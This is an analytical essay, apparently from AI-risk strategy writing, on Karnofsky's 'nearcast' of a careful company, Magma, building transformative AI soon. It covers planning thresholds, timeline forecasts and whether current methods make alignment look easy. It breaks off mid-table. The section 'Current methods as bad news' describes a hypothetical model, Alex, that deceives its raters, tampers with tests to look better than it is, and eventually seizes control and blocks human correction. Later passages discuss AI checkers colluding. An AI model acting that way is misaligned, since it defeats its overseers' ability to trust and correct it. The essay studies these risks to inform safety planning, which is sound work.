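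*Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives an idea of the gap. Davidson predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. If Magma were a year away from AI that can do every job, then on Davidson's estimate AI would have passed the 20% mark about two years earlier. The economy could still look fairly ordinary, because employers may be slow to use what AI can do, but anyone who followed the technology would know that the world was no longer like that of August 2022.

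Karnofsky kept the fast takeoff partly because it was easier to picture. It let him concentrate on a few large decisions, such as whether to deploy one very powerful system. In a slower takeoff, he wrote, a company might be deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to release a system slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than those already in use. He hoped to generalise from the large decisions to the small ones, but that may be harder than it sounds. If Magma has 6 to 24 months to spare and faces one decision, it can spend all that time testing one system. If it faces twenty, it has between nine days and about five weeks for each, unless it can regain some of its lead between releases.

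His other reason was a claim about the real world. He thought that takeoff is likely to be faster the sooner transformative AI arrives, so early arrival would look more like his scenario than late arrival would. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow and continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) A familiar argument for that view is that if researchers find the key techniques late, after the world has built up an enormous stock of computer chips, they can run far more AI at once and progress may jump. Researchers who find the techniques early have to wait for more chips. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the supply of chips limits progress. If a secret discovery brought transformative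 AI early by greatly reducing the computation needed for training, existing chips might be enough for a jump.

Karnofsky's admission is good evidence that his nearcast, taken as a whole, is not a forecast in disguise, since people do not normally forecast something and add that a central part of it probably won't happen. He also kept two assumptions that conflict, a barely changed world and AI a year away, and accepted the abrupt transition that followed. A forecaster who noticed the conflict would have revised one of them, perhaps by choosing a later date or by letting the economy change more beforehand.

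However, the admission doesn't settle whether Karnofsky expects transformative AI soon, since someone can doubt a fast takeoff and still be confident of early arrival. A critic who suspects an author of hiding a belief about dates needs to see the author's timeline, and Karnofsky had published his. His claim that early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely is a conditional forecast. If it is wrong, his analysis of Magma may still be correct, but he has one less reason to think early arrival would resemble the Magma scenario.

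### From the nearcast back to other worlds

Karnofsky promised to relax his assumptions about date and method after working through the scenario. An analyst who takes this second step can tell readers which conclusions depend on the scenario and which would hold in many futures.

His next extension of the scenario, a post about how Magma should deploy its systems, added conditions instead. He kept the company, the year and the 6 to 24 months of possible delay, though he explained that the whole story could run longer because Magma would keep trying to stay ahead of less careful developers. He added the IAIA, a fictional International AI Agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones, and assumed that Magma and the agency both behave well and trust each other. He called this a "relatively rosy setup". It helped him lay out what good actors could do, but each added condition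 makes the whole scenario less probable.

In the post's last phase, after the danger from misaligned AI has fallen to a low level, Karnofsky allowed that several rounds of AI systems helping to build stronger ones might have left little of today's world recognisable. That unfamiliar world is a result of the scenario rather than its starting point. Starting from a different world, with other techniques or thirty more years of politics behind it, would have been a different exercise.

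In 2023 Karnofsky relaxed more of his assumptions, giving up the single year and the careful company. The story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* starts a few years before transformative AI, with customer service systems, and passes through a period in which AI helps a research team about as much as a top scientist would. AI systems end up running companies and countries only after a long series of warnings and arguments. The story's world is similar to the present only in the opening part, though Karnofsky noted twice that events could move faster than he described.

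*Success without dignity* also mentions two stories in which things go well, one with a relatively gradual takeoff and one with a more sudden one. Both rely on a leading AI company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices, so Karnofsky then asked what might happen without those choices. He assumed that the research fields concerned with misaligned AI would see essentially no further growth in size or influence and produce no very surprising insights. He still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%. In one respect this made his world more like the present than before, since he assumed no growth in fields that one would expect to grow.

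Karnofsky also discussed other techniques, but stayed close to those he knew. He listed additions that might be enough to make the language models of 2023 transformative: more scale, training on images or video, better handling of very long texts, and software that lets a model hand out tasks to copies of itself. He guessed that real training would depart from this shortest path. Neither of the two 2023 posts works through what Magma, or anyone else, should do if transformative AI is decades away or comes from an unrelated technique. He varied the speed of the takeoff and the quality of the people in charge, which was a real part of what he had promised, but he changed little about the date or the method.

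When Lifland and his co-author reworked the plan for Magma, they listed some remaining questions, including how plausible the nearcast's assumptions were and how Magma's strategy should change if those assumptions changed, for instance if Magma were a government. They also raised a good doubt about Magma's assumed lead of 6 to 24 months. They suggested that Magma may have more than two years before anyone else develops transformative AI if AI companies can cooperate, but less than six months if the companies compete and steal each other's secrets. A lead between those two lengths could therefore be the least likely.

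If they are right, Karnofsky's window is a poor compromise between two more probable situations. If, for example, only a quarter of the early worlds that resemble today's have a lead of 6 to 24 months, the forecaster's 8% falls to 2%. The advice changes too. A company with three years to spare can start research that would be pointless for one with three months, and a company whose secrets are leaking should deal with that before planning any long delay. Lifland indicated which way his own estimate would move, but not how far. He would be more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe if timelines were longer, and perhaps much more pessimistic if Magma had less time or took less care.

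A nearcast without the return step is still not a forecast, because its author makes no claim about how likely the scenario is or what would happen outside it. But readers who have to act also need some view of other scenarios, and it is easiest to assume that those resemble the one described. Readers who assume this reach the same estimate of overall risk as someone certain of the scenario, however unlikely they think the scenario is. They are then using the nearcast as a forecast.

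An author can prevent much of this by checking which conditions each of her recommendations depends on, without having to analyse every possible future. Karnofsky's post on deployment recommended that AI companies build extremely strong information security. That advice depends very little on the scenario, since a stolen model could be dangerous whatever method produced it, and if transformative AI arrived late, the main drawback would be that companies had spent money on protection too soon. His hope that careful developers will keep the most advanced systems depends on the scenario much more. If transformative AI is thirty years away, the careful company that leads today may not exist by then, and helping it pull ahead now may only make its competitors hurry. Advice about giving a model accurate feedback depends mostly on the training method, and could be as useful in 2050 as next year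 if companies still train their systems that way.

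## What acting on a nearcast commits a planner to believe

A planner who acts on a nearcast must think there is some chance that transformative AI will arrive soon, though an author can write one without taking a view on how likely that is. For a safety team, spending a year preparing for that scenario makes sense only if the team thinks the scenario is likely enough, or the preparation valuable enough, to justify giving up other work.

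### The planning threshold

Suppose a planner has one more month of work to assign. She can prepare for the AI to arrive early, perhaps by writing a procedure for shutting down a dangerous system that is already in use. Or she can prepare for it to arrive late, perhaps by training students who might be senior officials in 2045. For simplicity, suppose each kind of work helps only if the AI arrives when she prepared for it.

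Write p for her credence in early arrival. Let g_s be the good that a month of early preparation does if arrival is early, and g_l the good that the alternative does if arrival is late. Early preparation has the higher expected value when

p × g_s > (1 − p) × g_l,

which rearranges to

p > g_l / (g_s + g_l).

The fraction on the right is the planning threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two gains, so the planner can use it without defining a unit of good.

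If early preparation does five times as much good as the alternative, the threshold is about 17%. It rises to 50% if the gains are equal, and to 67% if early preparation does only half as much good. A planner with a five-to-one ratio can therefore expect the AI to arrive late and still act on the nearcast without contradiction. A planner with a one-to-two ratio can do so only if she thinks early arrival is at least twice as likely as late arrival.

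Few plans are useless if the date turns out wrong, so the two gains are differences: g_s is how much better early preparation does than the alternative if AI arrives early, and g_l is how much worse it does if AI arrives late. Suppose early preparation is worth 5 if AI arrives early and 0.6 if it arrives late, while the alternative is worth 0 if AI arrives early and 1 if it arrives late. The threshold falls to 0.4 / 5.4, or about 7%. People who favour short-term work often argue that it is more useful when AI arrives late than long-term work is when AI arrives early. If they are right, a planner needs less confidence in early arrival than the simple formula suggests.

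g_l also depends on whether the planner can wait. If she could do the long-term work just as well in 2035, she would lose little by putting it off, and g_l should count only that small loss. But Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill warn in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that some of this work would suffer from delay. For example, a student who starts training ten years late will not be a senior official in 2045.

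Some preparation helps only if all of a nearcast's conditions hold, and for that preparation, p in the formula should be the planner's credence in the whole description. The forecaster in the previous section gave a 20% probability to early arrival, but only 8% to early arrival in a world like today's. A five-to-one ratio is enough to justify early preparation at 20%, but at 8% she would need a ratio above 11.5 to one.

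Repeating the plan commits a planner to more than making it once. A team might have a threshold of one in six (about 17%), plan two years ahead, and expect to keep doing so for a decade if transformative AI hasn't arrived. It must then expect to give at least a one-in-six chance to each two-year window it reaches, so the chance of arrival within the decade is at least 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. The team can make its first two-year plan while thinking early arrival improbable, but it can't adopt the plan as a standing policy and also think transformative AI is probably decades away. With a threshold of 7%, the minimum chance over the decade is about 30%.

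### Dividing the effort

The formula is meant for the next unit of effort, and it gives a strange result when applied to everything a large team does. With a five-to-one ratio, a team that put the probability of early arrival at 16% would do no work on it, but raising that estimate to 18% would move the whole team onto it. In practice, the gain from each unit of effort shrinks as a team does more of the same thing. The first person to test a system for deception may find obvious problems, and the twentieth will probably find subtler ones or none.

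A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount of good, and let g_s and g_l now measure what a doubling is worth. If the team gives a share x of its effort to early arrival, it should choose x to maximise

p × g_s × ln(x) + (1 − p) × g_l × ln(1 − x).

The best share is the one at which another hour would do equally well on either side:

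x = p × g_s / (p × g_s + (1 − p) × g_l).

With a five-to-one ratio, a team whose credence in early arrival is 15% should give it 47% of its effort, and a team at 20% should give it 56%. A team at the old threshold of 17% should give it half, and even a team at 5% should give it about a fifth.

A planner who does *some* work on a nearcast therefore reveals very little about her timeline, but a team that devotes 95% of its effort to early arrival reveals much more. In this model, with the same ratio, that split is best only for a team that puts the probability of early arrival at about 79%. A team with a lower estimate could still reasonably choose it if other people are already covering the later dates. If a hundred teams share the work, each can specialise completely while the total stays balanced. An engineer inside a leading AI company and a sixteen-year-old choosing a degree may well hold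 the same timeline and rightly prepare for different parts of it.

### Why early arrival might offer more leverage

A planner needs an argument to justify a ratio of five to one. Karnofsky's case for nearcasting rested partly on such an argument, that we would have the least time to react if transformative AI arrives early, and others have since supplied the premises.

The most familiar premise is that AI's dangers will be neglected if it comes soon. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the people who deal with its dangers will mostly be those already working on them, whereas by 2045 world leaders and large institutions will probably have joined in. A post on the blog Multiplier, which draws on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, pairs this with the premise that a planner who expects transformative AI soon has a fair idea of which companies will build it, by what methods and under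 which politicians, and can aim her work accordingly. Work for 2045 has to allow for companies and techniques that may not exist yet.

Early arrival is also supposed to be more dangerous because it would be a surprise, which would leave more risk for a planner to remove. Taylor and MacAskill argue that the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to help train, monitor and contain stronger ones, and that these methods work less well if capabilities jump. They also expect faster takeoffs on shorter timelines, which would give officials less time to respond. Finally, preparation for 2028 has to happen before then, while at least some work on later dates can wait.

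The premise about danger is weaker than it sounds. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that in one respect faster arrival makes power-seeking AI less likely. He had expected companies to train AI on long, open-ended tasks such as making money by any means, which might reward a system for gathering power. He said companies had got further than he expected by training on short, narrow tasks, and the sooner they succeed with these, the less they need the riskier training. Taylor and MacAskill also allow that the current approach may be unusually safe, though they still think longer timelines carry less risk overall.

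Greater danger does not always mean greater leverage either, because the planner's effort also has to change the outcome. Karnofsky described, without accepting it, a view under which the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so that safety work barely helps at first, then helps a great deal around some critical point. On a logistic curve, the standard version, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the current chance of success.

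Suppose s is 5% if the AI comes early and 50% if it comes late. The products are 0.0475 and 0.25, so a month's work on late arrival does about five times as much good as a month's work on early arrival, and the planning threshold rises to 84%. If s is instead 70% for early arrival and 95% for late, the products are 0.21 and 0.0475, and the threshold drops to 18%. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about which case to work on. The leverage argument works best for people who think things will probably go well given enough time.

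Multiplier considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. If she treats a median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline, she gets seven years of work without the degree or five better years with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the options tie. The post then applies the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that she should use a whole distribution over dates, and the degree comes out slightly ahead.

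The post then uses the dates of the most important decisions about the technology instead of the date the technology arrives. Greenblatt gave roughly a 25% chance to the full automation of AI research and development by September 2028. But he placed only about 15% of the importance of decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The first figure is above the 17% threshold, but the 15% is below it. On these figures, the student should take the degree, because she would give up the 15 points before 2029 but gain 40% of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036, or 18 points.

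The author then multiplies the importance of the years before 2029 by three, to account for leverage, and divides the importance of the years after 2036 by three. Once the total is scaled back to 100%, the years before 2029 hold about 44%. The student would now lose 44 points to gain about 17, so she should go straight to work. That becomes the better choice once the multiplier for the early years passes 1.2, since 15 × 1.2 = 18. Three is well above 1.2, but it has a weak basis. The author adapted it from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question and says it may be totally wrong.

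### What later arrival offers

Forethought's two authors accept that early arrival of fully automated AI research and development is more neglected and more dangerous, but deny that this alone decides which arrival date to plan for. They compare arrival at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and consider only how much effort would help in each case.

Their first consideration on the other side is the growth of the effective altruism community, a major source of money and staff for AI safety. They put its historical growth at 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources roughly two to six times. The extra people would also know more, because researchers have analysed some plausible dangers in depth only in the last few years. Slower progress might also leave a longer period in which AI systems are about as capable as people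 and still under control. A funder could then pay for AI systems to do a great deal of safety research, without recruiting and training people.

They also estimated how valuable the future would be if a takeover were prevented. Preventing one does less good if a small group of people then seizes power, or if a war follows. So they multiplied four estimated probabilities for each date: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Taylor's estimates are 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. MacAskill's are far lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, but also rise between the two dates. The main problem for 2027 was the risk that a handful of people end up in control. Both authors' estimates drop again for 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more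 influence by then.

Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's numbers, and 54% more by MacAskill's. A planner can use these ratios directly in the threshold formula.

| Effect of the planner's work on takeover risk | Threshold with Taylor's values | Threshold with MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|
| Same reduction in 2027 and 2035 | 56% | 61% |
| Three times the reduction in 2027 | 30% | 34% |

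Here p is the credence in the 2027 scenario, given that one of the two happens. The threefold advantage is only an illustration, but Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once have a large enough advantage to favour the early date. They doubt that funders have such an advantage, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

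The calculation is different for people who work on improving the future *after* a takeover has been avoided, because their work counts only if humanity gets that far. Taylor and MacAskill think this is more likely on longer timelines. If the chance were 50% for early arrival and 80% for late arrival, and the possible improvement were the same, the threshold for focusing on early arrival would be 0.8 / 1.3, or about 62%. The higher takeover risk that leads people preventing takeovers to focus on early arrival is therefore a reason for this group to focus on later dates. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend dates around 2045 for them.

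They call the piece a rough research note and say that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 ahead, so the figures deserve little trust. One person making two honest guesses could produce a larger gap than the one between 0.21 and 0.27. The conceptual point is more reliable. A planner who counts only how much risk she can remove leaves out one of the two factors in the product.

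Long projects can also be worth choosing even if the AI might arrive before they finish. A project that needs five years to produce results fails if the AI arrives first, but if the chance of that is 20%, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. It remains the better choice if, when finished in time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. Founding an organisation or a field of research can easily meet that threshold for the right person, though the threshold is higher if early work has extra value.

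### Which forecasters meet the threshold

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

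The assumption in those dates is easy to miss. Multiplying the experts' medians, which is only approximate, gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition of AGI is also stricter than Karnofsky's. A system that automated most scientific research inside one company, and was never sold, could transform the world without meeting it.

Another question in the same survey is closer to his definition because it is about effects. Experts gave on average a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will be comparable in importance to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, well above the figure for AGI at almost the same date.

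The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such a company might still need people to decide which research to do. In the group's spring update, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

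One of the group's methods can be checked by hand. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028 if the count starts in August 2026. His colleague Brendan Halstead got probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the group's full model, but he thought these too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

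The group now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so these are not forecasts in the strict sense. Anyone who uses Halstead's 60% has to multiply it by the chance that this assumption holds, then add the chance that it fails and the forecast event happens anyway. If the event could not happen by 2030 without full-speed development, the result would be below 50% if the chance of full speed were under 83%, and below 17% if it were under 28%.

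| Forecaster | Event | Credence | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI by 2039 | about 20% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert average | effects at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040 | 35% | 17% |
| Greenblatt, as given by Multiplier | full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 | 25% | 17% |
| Greenblatt, as given by Multiplier | the same by March 2031 | 50% | 17%; level with 50% |
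| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder by January 2030, at full speed | 60% | 17% and 50% |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | the same by January 2035, at full speed | 80% | 17%, 50% and 67% |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes transformatively powerful AI as plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, without giving exact figures. This is a slower timeline than the AI company Anthropic's official prediction. It meets the 50% threshold over ten years, but "plausible" could mean more or less than 17% over five.

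Every forecaster in the table meets the lowest threshold, but the experts do so only if "early" extends to 2039 or 2040. A planner who justified a five-to-one ratio by imagining arrival in 2028 cannot keep that ratio while using the longer period to raise her credence, because with thirteen years to prepare, the problem would be less neglected and the world less familiar. If "early" means before 2030, the probability the experts give to AGI must be below 20%, perhaps far below, and the published figures do not show whether it reaches 17%.

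She can act without deciding who is right. If she gives equal weight to someone who puts early arrival at 5% and someone who puts it at 60%, her own credence is 32.5%, almost twice the lowest threshold. Deep disagreement among informed people can therefore justify some preparation for early arrival, even if she finds neither side convincing. It is a much weaker reason to prepare when the work has a threshold of 50% or more.

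### When the condition comes to look likely

A planner whose credence in early arrival rises to 90% no longer needs the leverage argument. Early preparation is the better choice unless the alternative would do more than nine times as much good, and for most work it would not. She is then acting because she expects the AI soon, and she should say so, since readers who know her earlier work may think her plan is a precaution against something improbable.

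But other people's opinions tend to change along with hers. Suppose her credence in the early date rises from 20% to 70%, and the same news brings in so many researchers that the ratio of gains falls from 5 to 0.5. Early preparation was worth 1.25 times the alternative before the news (0.2 × 5 / 0.8) and is worth about 1.17 times the alternative after it (0.7 × 0.5 / 0.3). The early date has become more than three times as likely, yet the case for spending the next month on early preparation is slightly weaker. Forecasts can move quickly enough for this to matter. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average expected time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period.

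Karnofsky's career since 2022 shows why a change in someone's work is poor evidence that their timeline has changed. He ended his 2021 series with a "call to vigilance" because he had no actions to recommend. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, he had joined Anthropic, where his wife was president, and he listed 39 projects that he wanted people to take on. They included training deceptive models to study them and finding out whether a system can pretend to be less capable than it is. He explained the change mostly by saying that AI systems had become capable enough to be worth studying and that researchers could now tell whether an idea had worked. In the formula, this is a rise in g_s, which would justify more work on early arrival even if p had not changed.

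His clearest numerical estimate of the speed of events was again conditional. If AI systems come to match human researchers at AI research and development, he thought there was about a 50% chance that the next six to twelve months would bring at least as much progress as several earlier years. That estimate is about how a takeoff would go, not when it would start.

The interview also suggests that one of a nearcast's conditions can become more likely while another becomes less likely. In 2022 Karnofsky gave Magma 6 to 24 months of breathing space. In 2025 he said that too many developers do not want to slow down at all, and that if Anthropic withdrew from the race, its competitors would be delighted. Over those years, a planner might raise the probability of early arrival from 15% to 60% and lower the probability of Magma's breathing space, given early arrival, from 40% to 10%. The probability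 of both would still be 6%. The planner would then have good reason to prepare for early arrival, but no more reason than before to rely on advice that needs a year's delay.

A planner can at least watch for signs that her credence should change. Karnofsky recommended tracking how well AI systems do AI research, partly because companies already try to automate that work every day, which produces evidence without a special experiment. A team could write down in advance which results would move its credence above or below its threshold, and what it would then stop doing.

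## Does assuming current methods make alignment look easier than it is?

A planner who prepares for early arrival also needs to know how dangerous it would be, and a critic of nearcasting could say that a nearcast gives her too hopeful an answer. The charge runs as follows:

1. The author of a nearcast fixes the training methods at those in use when she writes.
2. She gives them to a careful company that has months to spare.
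3. The remedies she considers are therefore extensions of techniques that researchers already know.
4. So success looks likelier than it is.

Assuming current methods could make alignment look easier than it is in two ways. An author may overrate the chance of success within her scenario, perhaps because remedies come to mind more easily for familiar systems. Or her estimate may be sound, but the scenario may be more favorable than most of the futures her readers face, and they may apply the estimate to those futures anyway. To judge whether assuming current methods does mislead, we need to know which of her assumptions are favorable.

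### Current methods as bad news

Cotra also held the training methods fixed, and she concluded that they lead to takeover by default. Her argument starts with the human ratings that Magma uses to train its model, Alex. During this training, Alex becomes a good planner and comes to understand that it is a trained model, how its training works, and how its human raters think.

The raters make systematic mistakes, so honest work doesn't always get the best rating. For example, Alex might write a program that tampers with the tests so that it appears to run better than it does. If nobody notices, training rewards the tampering. The strategy that gets the most reward is therefore to look safe and obedient at all times, and to deceive the raters when doing so would raise the rating and they wouldn't notice. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

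The damage is limited while Alex stays in the laboratory. Once Magma deploys it, many copies push research forward so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing. At some point the surest way for Alex to get high ratings is to seize control of the ratings and stop anyone from taking it back. Control would be just as useful to Alex if it had picked up some other goal in training. If Magma caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might only learn to wait for a better opportunity.

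Cotra also thought that ordinary safety work would hide the problem. She thought human ratings and a few obvious precautions were enough to stop a model from producing bigoted text or deleting a customer's code, problems a company must fix before it can sell the model. A company could therefore solve every safety problem its customers notice and still be heading for an AI takeover. In her scenario, current methods look adequate but are not, which is nearly the reverse of what the critic says a nearcast assumes.

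Karnofsky agreed with her about the default, arguing in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Some of the most pessimistic writers use the same premise. The case for doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with the claim that anything like current techniques will produce AI with strange drives that nobody chose.

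The early date also makes the outlook worse. Cotra found her scenario "significantly scarier" than the future she expected, because it left less time to develop safer training or to experiment on weaker systems. Karnofsky wrote *High-level hopes for AI alignment* partly to answer people who thought doom was certain if AI arrived early, because nobody had worked out how to align it.

Karnofsky's own writing gives the charge some support. In *Success without dignity*, he thought the shortest path from the models of 2023 to transformative AI looked relatively favourable. Predicting text might have given those models a humanlike concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and they had so little training by reward that they had few chances to learn that cheating works. Companies now rely on rewards much more, so a nearcast that assumed the methods of early 2023 may have assumed an unusually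 safe version of them.

We can't tell whether assuming current methods makes alignment look easier than it is, because nobody has a good estimate of how hard alignment would be with the methods that might replace them. A new technique might make alignment harder by making existing safety research useless, or it might make alignment easier if developers adopt it because people can follow its reasoning.

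A more worrying possibility is that alignment looks easier than it is because today's systems are weak, which could be true even if methods never changed. A comment on *Concrete reasons for hope about AI* suggests Soares would probably say that experiments on today's systems can reveal only so much, and that very little time will be left by the time anyone can study the deadliest problems. Karnofsky's nearcast is less exposed to this problem than it might seem, since he was writing about systems able to automate research, but he too had to guess how they would behave from much weaker ones.

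### A careful company with time to spare

Cotra thought takeover was more likely than not, while Karnofsky called the risk serious but not inevitable. They assumed the same training method, so that can't explain why his scenario is more hopeful. The more likely reason is that he assumed Magma would be cautious and have time. Neither gave an exact figure, so the size of the difference is unknown.

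Karnofsky was explicit about how much he had assumed, writing that the prognosis seems very bad if Magma is incautious. A careless company might train away each bad behaviour without asking what had caused it, and might neglect security because its systems did not yet seem dangerous. One of those systems could then escape and leave openings for its successors. He also thought that many useful measures would go well beyond what a company needs to make a good product.

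Time matters separately from caution, because adding staff can't always make up for a lack of time. AI systems might find a flaw in Magma's security in an afternoon, and patching it might take a day, but developing a secure operating system takes much longer. People also need time to work out which of two disagreeing AI systems is telling the truth.

A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligent AI, roughly estimated that takeover would be a third as likely (25% instead of 75%, for example) if people had three years to work on nearly human-level systems before those systems became obviously superintelligent. This is one person's judgement, and it concerns the speed of progress, while Magma's lead is over its competitors. But both kinds of delay give researchers time with systems that are dangerous enough to learn from and still weak enough to control. If a few years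 can matter that much, even a one-year lead is a very favorable assumption.

Assuming a world like today's doesn't have to make alignment look easier than it is. *Planning for extreme AI risks* starts Magma within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. It assumes that AI research can be readily automated within three years, and treats vastly superhuman AI within another year as plausible.

### Yudkowsky's warning

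Earlier in 2022, before Karnofsky wrote any nearcasts, Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, but that people should still work to improve the odds, however slightly. In the post, an imaginary questioner has a clever plan for saving the world. He grants that there are good arguments that it won't work, but asks whether he should act as if they are wrong, since everyone will die anyway if they are right.

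Yudkowsky argued that a person who reasons from something he believes to be false has "mentally stepped out of reality" and will rarely do it only once. Whenever he meets another unwelcome fact, he can say that he is doomed if it is true, so he may as well assume it isn't. Each assumption makes the world he is planning for less probable, and he usually isn't keeping count. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were ever a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once.

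He also expected survival to come, if at all, from some unforeseen piece of luck, which would help only people who had kept working on the problem as it really appeared. Someone who has spent years preparing for one particular lucky break is poorly prepared to use a different one.

The arithmetic behind the warning is simple. Suppose a scenario rests on four favourable assumptions: that the leading company is careful, that it has at least six months to spare, that its rivals don't steal its work, and that people can still check what its systems do. Give each a 60% chance and treat them as independent. All four hold together with probability

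0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

If alignment succeeds half the time when all four hold and 10% of the time otherwise, the overall chance of success is

0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15.

A reader who took the scenario's 50% as the real chance of success would overestimate that chance more than threefold, even though none of the four assumptions was far-fetched.

The example is a little pessimistic, because favourable conditions tend to occur together. A careful company may have careful rivals and better security. If the first assumption has a 60% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, all four hold 31% of the time and the overall chance of success rises to about 22%. Success may also be more likely when only one assumption fails. If the assumptions are independent, exactly three of the four hold about 35% of the time, and raising the chance of success in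 those cases from 10% to 30% also brings the total to about 22%. With either correction alone, the overall chance of success is still less than half of the scenario's.

The conditions of a nearcast must all hold at once, so their probabilities multiply, but one good safety measure might be enough for Magma. If it had three, each with a 40% chance of preventing disaster alone, and they failed independently, it would avoid disaster 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). In practice a system that can fool one check can probably fool others, so the real figure would be lower. Karnofsky suspected that much of the disagreement about alignment comes from whether people think many things have to fail before there is a disaster or many things have to go right to avoid one. He found neither picture clearly correct.

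Yudkowsky warned against acting on an assumption because the alternative is hopeless. Karnofsky had other reasons for most of his conditions, but the assumption of 6 to 24 months is closer to what Yudkowsky warned against, since Magma would have little to decide without it. A planner who spends years on projects that need those months, without ever asking how likely she is to have them, is doing what Yudkowsky described.

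*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that a dramatic and confident belief about technology has guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that the older beliefs proved wrong while the later ones look overconfident so far. That is a reason to doubt both his near-zero estimate of humanity's odds of survival and his rule that a plan which seems 40% likely to work in an untested field like this one will never work in reality. The point about multiplying assumptions does not depend on his record.

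### Whether the known remedies would be enough

Karnofsky's remedies mostly extend techniques researchers already knew. Magma would rate its systems more accurately, search for inputs that make them misbehave, try to read their internal workings, and use AI systems to check one another. He considered this last idea central. A checker built like the system it checks may spot opportunities for deception that no person would see, even if it is no more capable than that system. But people still have to decide which system to believe when two disagree, and the systems might collude. He regarded whether such checks would work as one of the main open questions.

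Lifland and his co-author used one of Karnofsky's suggestions to show that proposals of this kind can look easier than they are. Karnofsky had argued that even a slightly higher chance of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile for an AI. A supervisor could increase this effect by penalizing deceptions more heavily when they are harder to catch.

Suppose work that looks good earns a reward of 1. Magma's supervisors believe that they catch half of all deceptions, so they set the penalty at 2, and expect deception to earn

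0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

If they really catch only 5%, it earns

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85,

and training encourages it. They can make deception unprofitable by raising the penalty to 20, which brings its average reward down to −0.05. But if they also mistake one honest piece of work in twenty for deception, honest work earns −0.05 as well, and an AI that wants reward does best by doing nothing. The rewards here are invented, but Lifland and his co-author used the same error about detection, 50% believed and 5% real. They concluded that large penalties work only if supervisors know how much they miss and very rarely accuse an honest system. The AI may also have to care about the reward itself, which training doesn't guarantee.

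They were also more pessimistic than Karnofsky about how well people can judge arguments between AI systems. They cited an experiment in which reading one round of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text, and research showing that a dishonest debater can often make a fatal error very hard to find.

So the third premise describes Karnofsky's nearcast fairly, and the hidden difficulties somewhat support the conclusion. But the people who estimated Magma's chances did not treat the known remedies as nearly sufficient. Karnofsky gave no single figure, but said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of takeover in the nearcast below 10% or above 90%. Lifland put the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, and his co-author put it at 56%.

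Lifland added up four routes to success:

| Route to success | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
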